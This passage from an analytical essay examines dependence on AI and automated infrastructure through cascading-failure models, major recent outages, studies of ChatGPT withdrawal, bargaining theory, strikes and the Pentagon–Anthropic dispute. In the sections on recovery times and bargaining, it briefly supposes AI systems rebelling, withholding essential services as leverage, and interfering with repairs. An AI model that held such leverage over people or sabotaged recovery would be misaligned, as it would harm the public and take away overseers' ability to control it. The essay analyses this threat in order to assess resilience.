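Electricity, however, does not behave like the links in this model. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, point out that when a substation fails, its power spreads over every available path according to the laws of circuits, rather than just to neighbouring substations, and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. They simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared the size of each blackout with a simple measure of how many generators each point could still reach through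 the surviving links. The correlation was 0.477 over all the simulations and only 0.210 for random failures. Many disturbances that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts, so models based only on connections can make a grid look too safe as well as too fragile. The blackouts were simulated, but the simulation included overloads, which the simpler measure leaves out.

Coupling can even make a grid safer. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014, final version 2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues joined a model of the Polish grid to a communication network and disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random. They varied the share of grid nodes that had a communication link. These links let a control centre see which lines were overloaded and cut supply or demand at the right places before the lines failed.

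The result depended on what happened when a communication node lost power. In one version, the node had a battery and kept working. In a second, it could fail, and was more likely to do so the greater the local power shortage. In both versions, more coupling made the grid more robust, because the control centre stopped more cascades than the extra links started. In a third version, generators and customers dropped off the grid as soon as their communication node failed, and more coupling made the grid less robust. More coupling also always made the grid less robust in a model like Buldyrev's, run on the same grid, because that model had no control centre to stop cascades.

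The Polish grid also shows how badly wrong the 2.4554/k rule can be outside its assumptions. Korkali and colleagues' version has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of about 2.42 links per node. Under the rule, a fully interdependent pair of random networks with so few links would need more than 100 per cent of its nodes to hold together, so it would collapse before anything had failed. Real grids work, but they aren't random networks and don't depend on their computers as completely as the rule assumes. Buldyrev's model shows that mutual dependence can produce a sudden collapse, but it can't be used to estimate how close any country is to one.

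AI could make failures more or less likely to spread through the grid in these models. A better controller would find ways to relieve overloads that the present one misses, and Korkali and colleagues found that coupling helped by relieving overloads. But they assumed that the control centre always chose the best available action. An AI controller that sent wrong instructions through the same links could start failures in many places at once, and none of their three versions includes that case. Much also depends on what the power stations do when the controller stops sending instructions. If they hold their last settings, as in the first section's example, people have a few minutes to act, but if they shut down for safety, the grid behaves like the third version.

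### Small shocks and large ones

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) finds that when banks lend to one another, dense connections make the system more stable as long as shocks are small enough. Beyond a certain size of shock, the same connections spread the damage and make the system more fragile.

An example with invented figures shows why. Ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10 million pounds, and one fails with debts of 45 million unpaid. If it borrowed equally from the other nine, each loses 5 million and survives. If the banks are instead split into two separate groups of five, the four lenders in its group each lose more than 11 million and fail. If the unpaid debts are 180 million, each of the nine lenders in the dense system loses 20 million and fails. With two groups, the same four fail, and the five banks in the other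 group lose nothing.

Electricity networks have a similar trade-off. Regions that share spare capacity get through ordinary shortages more easily, but they may all run short in an extreme one. AI that moves power between regions more efficiently would probably strengthen both effects. Banks can divide a loss so that each takes a small part, but every operator that installs a faulty software update gets the whole fault. Sharing software therefore gives no protection even against small faults, which makes a shared AI model worse in this respect than a shared power reserve.

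The sociologist Charles Perrow took a broader view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He classed systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes when something goes wrong. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out problems. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators need time to work out what is happening but do not have it. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are normal, meaning that they follow from the design and will happen eventually, however careful the staff are.

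AI can make systems both more complex and more tightly coupled. Nobody can tell from inspecting a trained model how it will respond to a new combination of events. AI also finds savings by cutting spare capacity and waiting time, which removes the slack that keeps a system loosely coupled. Perrow warned that safety devices can themselves make a system more complex. Thapa and colleagues describe a possible modern case, in which AI protection systems at neighbouring sites react to one another's actions and amplify a disturbance that each was meant to damp.

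Perrow's theory is hard to test, because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling and did not say how often accidents should happen. In response, Todd La Porte and other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained crews run complex, tightly coupled operations with few disasters. Those crews practise constantly, so their record is less reassuring about control rooms where AI does the work that used to keep operators in practice. AI could also reduce complexity in Perrow's sense if it helped operators see an interaction they would have missed, for instance by tracing forty alarms to one broken valve.

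### Faster failures and faster repairs

Thapa and colleagues expect AI to make failures spread faster. They argue that physical failures can take hours to pass from one infrastructure to another, which gives operators time to respond, whereas linked AI systems could pass on a bad decision as fast as software runs. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Of the 226 sources they reviewed, 23 dealt with the spread of AI-related failures between systems, compared with 157 on new means of attack and defence. Parts of a grid cascade already happen too fast for people to respond. In Hines and colleagues' simulation, a relay disconnects a badly overloaded line after about five seconds, so only an automatic controller can act in time to help.

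Detecting faults faster has a limited effect if the later steps stay slow. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the whole time from the start of a fault until someone has contained it. If people take 10 minutes to notice a fault and 20 more to confirm it, decide what to do and get approval, AI that notices it in one second reduces the total from 30 minutes to about 20. The total falls much further only if the operator also lets AI decide and act, which is the step that creates dependence. Frequent false alarms could lengthen the response, because staff would learn to wait before believing an alarm.

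If p in the beta-factor formula stands for the share of time that a system is out of service, it depends on repair time. When AI helps crews find faults and so halves the average repair from eight hours to four, p halves as well. With three systems and b at 0.1, the share of time that all three are down falls from about one part in a thousand to one in two thousand. Faster repair reduces downtime from shared causes as much as from separate ones. But if the crews diagnose faults with the same model that runs the three systems, a failure of that model also takes away the tool they need to repair it, so the rare faults that stop everything take longer to fix even though ordinary repairs are quicker.

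A common cause can also start a cascade that separate faults almost never would. For a pair of interdependent networks with four links per node, Buldyrev's threshold is the failure of about 39 per cent of the nodes at the start. If each of 1,000 nodes had an independent 1 per cent chance of being down, about ten would be down at any moment, and the chance of 390 being down together would be negligible. If 400 of the nodes ran the same AI model, one bad update could disable all 400 in the same minute.

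## What outages and withdrawals have shown

On 19 July 2024, a single update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers that ran its software in less than an hour and a half. The update was a new file of detection rules. According to the company's root cause analysis, the rules required 21 pieces of information, but the program that applied them supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory and crashed the machine. An automatic checker had passed the file because the checker also contained an error. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

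CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but repairs took much longer. Most of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so someone had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes a machine (an invented figure), repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours. Even so, CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 25 July. The job was simple, and most of the organisations already had staff who could do it. The file contained rules rather than an AI model, so the case is evidence about shared software and only indirectly about AI.

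### Automation that spread failures

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, lost many of its services in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 because of a fault in its own automation. According to Amazon, the failure began with DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on. One program lists the network addresses where other programs can find the database. Three separate copies of a second program put those lists into use, so that the work continues if one copy fails. That night one copy ran very late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old lists and deleted the one that had just come into use. Other programs could no longer find the database, although it was still working.

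The automation could not repair the empty list, so engineers repaired it by hand nearly three hours after the trouble began. By then the system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and the queue grew so long that requests expired before it reached them. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system until the queue cleared. Later they turned off an automatic health check that kept taking working equipment out of service. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and it would probably have lasted longer if the engineers had not understood the automation well enough to improvise.

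Microsoft had a similar problem with queues in November 2026, when Outlook email and other Microsoft 365 services failed. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in the version of Windows that runs on its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to the right service. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that the company installed the defective change in July and saw no problems for more than three months. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the company had run its load tests mostly on older ones.

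On 12 November an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, onto the gateways that also carried email. About 14 per cent of the gateway capacity was already out of service, and North American traffic then reached its daily peak. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to working servers, which overloaded and failed too. At the worst point more than 80 per cent of the North American servers were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. Servers that came back met a backlog of traffic and failed again, a Microsoft executive explained in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026).

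Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause. It sells such tools and so has an interest in the answer, but it identified a specific defect, dated it and explained why tests had missed it, and this explanation doesn't depend on AI having played a part. The outage did take down Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, along with email. A company that had planned to rely on Copilot during an email failure would have lost both on the same day.

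### Power grids and air traffic

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, operators had time to act but did not know that they needed to. A US-Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. At 2.14 p.m. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. The operators' screens stayed on, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The server running the software failed at 2.41. A backup server took over, but it inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Operators elsewhere phoned to ask what was happening, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarms to confirm what the callers told them.

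Shortly before 4.06 another line disconnected, and overloads then spread across eight US states and Ontario in about seven minutes. The task force's analysis suggested that FirstEnergy could have prevented the spread by first cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually cut off. The alarm program was conventional software, but an AI system that summarised the grid for its operators could fail silently too.

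Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in a collapse too fast for anyone to stop by hand. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, an expert panel attributed the blackout to several factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control, differences in how generators regulated voltage, and generators in Spain that cut their output or disconnected.

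Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that, while many critics blamed the blackout in Spain on the country's dependence on renewable energy, the panel that investigated it cited the power system's inability to control excessive voltage. High voltage can damage equipment, so protective relays disconnect a generator when its voltage rises too far. If that generator was helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further and relays disconnect more generators. The panel does not list AI among the causes. Better automatic voltage control might even have prevented the blackout, since only a machine can respond within seconds.

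The US air-traffic outage of 13 November 2026 raised suspicions about AI because of its timing. Three days earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had extended an AI tool called SMART to all 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The FAA then stopped departures nationwide. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) called this only the second national ground stop since September 2001. The earlier one, in 2023, happened after contract workers accidentally deleted files from a system that sends safety notices to pilots.

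According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, workers were replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. This appeared to set off trouble at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where the equipment was about three weeks old. Data flooded the network, and older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The instability disrupted radar and communications with aircraft at 17 of the 22 centres. Engineers stabilised the network by blocking the two sites, and the FAA turned off the broadcasting function on the routers there and on about 60 similar ones.

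Nothing published so far documents that SMART contributed to the ground stop. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* reports denials from both the FAA and the company that makes the tool. SMART analyses schedules, weather and other data for the FAA's command centre, which sends recommendations to controllers, who make the decisions. Blake (2026), in *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop*, reports that the Homeland Security Secretary said his department was still investigating whether SMART had contributed. Both organisations that issued denials have a stake in the tool, so their statements are weaker evidence than the network's recovery once engineers blocked two sites unrelated to SMART. However, the underlying cause was still unknown on 15 November, so later findings could still change this assessment.

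### Recovery times

| Event | Cause and spread | Scale | Recovery | Part played by automation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Power lines touched trees while alarms were down; overloads then spread | About 50 million people; 61,800 MW | Up to four days in parts of the US; rolling blackouts for over a week in parts of Ontario | Failed alarms hid the faults; relays disconnected lines and power stations | US-Canadian task force |
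| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | A faulty file crashed every machine that loaded it | About 8.5 million Windows devices | File withdrawn in 78 minutes; about 97% of machines online within six days | An automatic check passed the file and automatic updates delivered it | CrowdStrike; Microsoft for the number of devices |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Voltage rose and generators disconnected, which raised it further | All load in continental Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW) | 16 hours in Spain, 12 in Portugal | Relays disconnected generators; voltage control was too weak | ENTSO-E; Digital Substation for the figures |
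| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Automation deleted a database's addresses; services that used it then failed | Many services that relied on one region, northern Virginia | About 14.5 hours | Started the failure, then prolonged it | Amazon |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A hidden defect stopped servers; rerouted traffic overwhelmed others | Over 80% of North American gateway servers at the worst point | Nearly 24 hours of disruption; Microsoft closed the incident on 14 November | Rerouting triggered the defect and spread the failure | Microsoft; El Cronista |
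| US air traffic, November 2026 | Data from router equipment flooded a network | 17 of 22 centres; about 12,462 cancellations that day, not all due to the outage | Flights resumed in under five hours | Routers sent the excess data; no documented part for AI | MeriTalk |

These times measure different things. The FAA let flights resume the same evening, but airlines still had to reposition aircraft and crews and get more than a million delayed travellers to their destinations. By the Monday, three days later, only 73 of 25,586 flights were cancelled. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but its customers spent days on repairs. An estimate of substitution time that stopped when engineers fixed the original fault would be somewhat short for the FAA and far too short for CrowdStrike.

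How long people can wait for a service to return also varies. An airline can keep its aircraft on the ground, which is inconvenient but safe. Email systems hold messages and send them later. Microsoft extended the time Exchange kept trying to send them from 24 hours to 48, and found no permanently lost business messages. Most customers cannot wait for electricity in this way, so a 16-hour power cut can do much more harm than a 24-hour email failure.

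Nearly all these services came back within days, which is good evidence that modern societies can absorb large failures. But people restored each one using something that still worked. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) describes how the two countries drew on hydroelectric plants and on power lines from France and Morocco. Some of the FAA's radio frequencies and radar feeds stayed available, so controllers could keep handling emergency and military flights. Amazon's engineers could still reach and override their own systems, and the staff who repaired the computers CrowdStrike had crashed needed only a keyboard and instructions.

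All these recoveries relied on people who could work without AI, so they don't show how a society without such people would cope. No one tried to stop the repairs in these six cases, either. Even after the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, crews could restore power by going to substations and switching equipment by hand. An AI system trying to keep a service down might also interfere with the repairs, so accidents are a poor guide to how long a rebellion would last.

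But AI could also have shortened some outages. Microsoft's engineers concluded only at 19.20 UTC on 12 November, about three hours after the trouble started, that they were dealing with unavailable servers rather than a surge in traffic. FirstEnergy's operators went well over an hour without realising that their alarms had stopped. An AI monitor that worked separately from the failed systems might have spotted either problem sooner. A much simpler program that checked every minute whether the alarm software was responding might also have caught the alarm failure sooner.

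### When people lose AI itself

Failures of AI services are more direct evidence of dependence on AI, but providers' records contain little about the effects. Anthropic's incident record for 2026 includes a global outage of its AI model Claude on 2 June. Such a record shows when customers lost the service, but not what they could no longer do or how much of the work they made up later. An hour without Claude might barely affect one customer but force another to close its help desk. Having a second AI provider does not always help. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT and other services around the world, so a customer who switched to another AI service that used Cloudflare might have found that one down too.

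The best measurements of lost output come from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The two main studies of programmers during the ban reached different results. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the work of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the four days before the ban and the four days after it began. They found no significant overall change in quantity or quality, though users closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests for improvements).

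Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ban on ChatGPT, four weeks during it and four weeks after. They used the French and Portuguese developers to estimate what the Italians would have done with ChatGPT. They estimated that the ban reduced the Italians' productivity by 6.4 per cent and their use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4 per cent. They measured productivity by counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes.

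Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to show the effect, because software projects repeat rounds of design, coding and testing. That could explain why Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall loss, but it explains less well why the two studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that they gained the most productivity from it. The longer study is probably the better guide to a sustained withdrawal, but it relies on Italian, French and Portuguese developers otherwise following the same trends. It also covers only public projects, which leaves out the private code of most banks and utilities.

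The 6.4 per cent loss is an average over all the Italian developers in the data, including those who never used ChatGPT, which may help explain why it looks small for a tool that programmers use so much. If a quarter of them used it (a hypothetical share) and the others lost nothing, the users' average loss would have been about 26 per cent. Some users may also have switched to other AI tools or evaded the ban, though Bonabi and colleagues conclude that this made little difference to their results.

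The loss can also be estimated from the productivity that AI adds. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which workers used AI in their normal jobs, and reports productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent. A worker whose output rose by 30 per cent with AI, from 100 units to 130, would lose 23 per cent by going back to 100. For a gain of 15 per cent, the loss would be 13 per cent. This calculation assumes that workers return to their old level, so it leaves out any further loss from forgotten skills. The Italian ban could hardly have revealed such a loss, because ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban started and nearly every developer had learned to program without it.

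Developers may be more dependent now. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 people who work in software. Most said they routinely used language models because the models made them more productive, and some turned to a model before reading the documentation or asking a colleague. They also said they still checked the models' output, which should keep some of their skills in use. These findings are self-reported, and nobody tested how well the respondents worked without the models.

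A small diary study comes closer to such a test. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to give them up for four working days. The ten people whose results they analysed were six students, a junior software developer, an English teacher, a content creator and a DJ. They wrote 200 diary entries between them and then gave interviews. Many had underestimated how long their work would take. Some worked overtime or accepted lower standards, and others abandoned tasks or put them off until the study ended. Some asked other people for help, which they had expected to be a burden on everyone. Two of them found it more useful than asking a model.

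The participants also reported some benefits, such as understanding their work better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves. But all ten said that using language models had held back their skills. The junior developer, who had got used to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it, described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". The study did not measure output, and its participants were chosen because they already depended heavily on AI, so it cannot show how common such problems are or how much they reduce output.

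It may also understate what these people would lose in a real outage. They knew in advance that the withdrawal would last four days, they could quit, and they could postpone work, which a grid operator cannot do when demand is rising. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

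## When dependence gives one side power over the other

A supplier gains power from a customer's dependence only if the customer cannot switch to another supplier. The student who could not have done a coding assignment without ChatGPT depended heavily on AI, but OpenAI had very little power over her. If the company had tripled its price, she could have moved to a competitor's chatbot the same afternoon.

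Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned this idea into a general theory. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A supplies, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. The theory sets the two equal:

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

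The same holds in reverse, so each side can have power over the other. On this view, it makes little sense to call an AI company powerful without saying over whom. A company may have great power over a utility that built its control room around the company's model and almost none over a student.

Emerson's own example is two children who have only each other to play with. They are evenly matched, and they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The befriended child now has an alternative, and Emerson expects that child slowly to dominate the original playmate, even if none of the children understands why. Similarly, an AI company that supplies one country's grid gains some power over that country when it wins a second country's grid as a customer, although nothing in the first country has changed.

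The weaker side can restore the balance by wanting the service less, by finding other suppliers, by making the stronger side value the relationship more, or by joining with others so that the stronger side has no one else to deal with. Emerson distinguishes these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values so that complying hurts less. Forster's characters did this when they got used to the mouldy fruit, but they still needed the Machine as much as before.

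Albert Hirschman had already applied similar reasoning to trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that can break off trade has influence over a partner that would suffer from the break. The influence grows with the partner's gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be for the partner to find other buyers and suppliers. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade. Stopping all trade between them would have ended the same shipments for both countries, but only Bulgaria's economy would have suffered badly. A large AI company has the same kind of influence over a water company that buys its control software, because the water company would suffer far more if the sales stopped.

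Having many trading partners does not always protect a country from pressure. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, internet traffic and similar services tend to pass through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries messages between banks worldwide. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained its records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions. Those banks dealt with many foreign banks but reached nearly all of them through SWIFT.

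An AI model that many utilities reach through one company's data centres could become a hub of this kind. To exploit it, the state where the company is based would also need laws that let it give the company orders, a condition Farrell and Newman stress. Using a hub this way gives every country that sees it happen a reason to build a rival. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* groups weaponised interdependence with espionage and subversion as limited forms of conflict, distinct from traditional war between states.

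### What each side gets without a deal

John Nash's theory of bargaining, published in 1950, shows how alternatives affect the terms of a deal. Suppose people and some other party can produce 100 units of benefit by working together. The other party might be the company that runs a grid's AI, a foreign government or, in the argument about rebellion, the AI systems themselves. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if they make no deal. If they can divide the benefit freely, Nash's solution gives each side its outside option plus half of what remains after subtracting both outside options from the 100 units.

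| Situation | People's outside option | Other side's outside option | Remainder | People get | Other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People have a working fallback | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| The fallback has decayed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The other side can also manage alone | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Both sides can manage alone | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

People's share falls from 70 to 30 by the third row, although the two sides still produce 100 together and the other side has not had to carry out any threat. Half of the loss comes from people letting their fallback decay. The other half comes from an improvement in the other side's fallback, for example because the company finds other customers. In general, people get 50 plus half the difference between their fallback and the other side's, so each unit of fallback they lose reduces their share by half a unit.

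People get 50 in both the second row and the fourth, but the two situations differ in how much is lost if talks fail. All 100 units are lost when neither side has an alternative, but only 20 are lost when each side has an option worth 40. Emerson made the same point when he wrote that balance does not remove power from a relationship. Two parties that need each other badly may be evenly matched, and each can still make the other do a great deal.

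Nash's formula probably overstates the value of some fallbacks. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in the 1980s that an option that a party can take only by leaving the talks for good doesn't affect the outcome unless it is better than the deal on offer. If people would get 50 by staying, nobody will believe their threat to leave for 40. The formula fits better when people can use the fallback during the dispute and still make a deal later. A control room that can switch to manual operation for a month therefore has a stronger bargaining position than one whose only alternative is to replace its whole system permanently.

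The model also shows what a party needs in order to have leverage. It must be able to make people worse off without a deal, and they must expect it to do so. That requires five things:

1. The party controls a service that people need.
2. It can withhold the service. A company that has installed a program on a customer's own computers may have no way to stop it.
3. The suppliers act together. If one of three stops, customers can turn to the other two.
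4. People believe the threat. Withholding a service usually costs the supplier something too, so they may suspect a bluff.
5. The substitution time is longer than people can bear the harm.

### Why some strikes succeed and others fail

Strikes are a good test of these conditions, because strikers try to change other people's decisions by withholding something those people need. In November 1973 British coal miners stopped working overtime, a few weeks after Arab oil producers had cut supplies and sharply raised the price of oil. To save coal, Edward Heath's Conservative government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week from January 1974. The miners began a full strike in February. Heath called an election and lost office, and the Labour government that followed settled the strike with a large pay rise.

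In March 1984 the miners went on strike again, this time against pit closures. Coal produced a larger share of Britain's electricity than it had ten years earlier, so the miners should have been in a stronger position if reliance alone decided such disputes. They stayed out for a year without causing general power cuts, and went back without an agreement.

Margaret Thatcher's government had prepared for the strike by building up coal stocks at power stations. Once it began, the electricity industry burned much more oil, and most miners in Nottinghamshire went on working. The oil and the Nottinghamshire coal made the stocks last longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the power stations hold enough coal for ten weeks of normal use. If oil and the working pits meet 60 per cent of the stations' needs, the stock has to meet only 40 per cent and lasts 25 weeks. If they meet 80 per cent, it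 lasts 50 weeks. Meanwhile the strikers were living without wages, so delay favoured the government.

The two strikes differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the stocks mattered. The 1984 strike began as winter was ending, and the miners' union had divided its members by not holding a national ballot. A better comparison is with February 1981, when Thatcher's government withdrew a plan to close pits because a strike was likely and stocks were low. In 1984 she faced the same union over the same issue and did not give way. The union had a new leader by then, but the larger stocks are still a likely reason for the different result.

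Air traffic controllers in the United States seemed to be in an even stronger position than the miners, because airlines could not stockpile air traffic control. About 13,000 of them walked out on 3 August 1981, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000. The FAA reduced flights and staffed its control rooms with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike. Most flights were running again within days, though the agency took years to rebuild its workforce.

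The controllers had control of a vital service and carried out their threat to withhold it, acting together in large numbers. They lost because the FAA could restore an acceptable service quickly, even though full recovery took years. Reagan was also willing to accept fewer flights, which in Emerson's terms means he wanted the service less. Many of the supervisors who filled in had once been controllers. If they had only ever watched software direct aircraft, the FAA would have had far fewer people who could fill in.

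An AI company would have some advantages over a union. The miners' leaders had to persuade people in every coalfield to give up their wages, and in Nottinghamshire they mostly failed. A company that supplies one model to fifty utilities can cut them all off with a single decision. But it would lose its income from all fifty at once, and it has offices, bank accounts and managers that a government can reach.

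### Who holds the leverage now

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the clearest recent case of such leverage. MyJoyOnline's copy of a BBC report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes how widely the US military was using Claude by 2026. Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets.

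The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed compelling the company to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Within days he instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and, on 27 February, gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

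The Pentagon had limited leverage as a customer because Anthropic could raise enough money elsewhere to afford losing the contract. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* puts the contract at up to $200 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public that November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

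The government therefore targeted Anthropic's other customers by barring defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. It used the Pentagon's central place in the defence industry much as a state uses a hub in Farrell and Newman's theory. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that estimate.

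In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Hegseth's action was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* reports that the ban on all business with Anthropic had no basis in statute, as the government conceded. But the Pentagon had also acted under a second law, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

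Dependence on Claude slowed the Pentagon's effort to stop using it but did not make the Pentagon give in. Lin had written in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. But it missed its August deadline and did not announce that it had stopped until 5 October, more than seven months after Hegseth's order. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran the week before the announcement. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, took the delay as a sign that such tools are "not just plug and play".

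Seven months is probably an overestimate of the time needed to replace Claude. Claude kept working throughout, so staff who liked it had little reason to hurry, and the BBC could not establish why the deadline was missed. The Pentagon may also have stopped using Claude less completely than the October announcement implied. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview on 20 November in which a senior Pentagon official was asked whether the department still used Claude at all. The official ruled out only war activities, supply-chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses.

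Even so, the outcome counts against the idea that a supplier wins once its product is embedded deeply enough. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay written during the dispute, predicted that the government would almost certainly have to accept defeat because so many of its systems used Claude. Instead, the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

Neither side had enough power to overcome the other's resistance. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. Nash's model allows for this outcome. If the Pentagon could get 60 elsewhere and Anthropic 50, the total would exceed the 100 they could produce together, so no deal could satisfy both. However, the model omits the important fact that both sides treated the terms as a matter of principle and not as a benefit to divide.

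Anthropic's leverage was also weak because it could do little to withhold what it had already supplied. Lin found that the company had no backdoor access to models running in national security systems. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate those models after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Pentagon could therefore look for a replacement while the old system kept running. A power company whose AI runs on the supplier's computers might not have that time, and would need a fallback on the day the supplier stopped.

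Few customers could fight a supplier as the Pentagon did. A town's water company cannot threaten to drive away an AI company's other customers or invoke emergency powers, though its government might do so on its behalf. Companies that use AI can also be harmed by a dispute they have no part in. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models remain exposed to legal risk and disruption.

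The government's victory on appeal may also affect other AI companies. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour, and would discourage developers from setting safety limits. If they are right, a government could control how AI companies restrict their products without owning the companies. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

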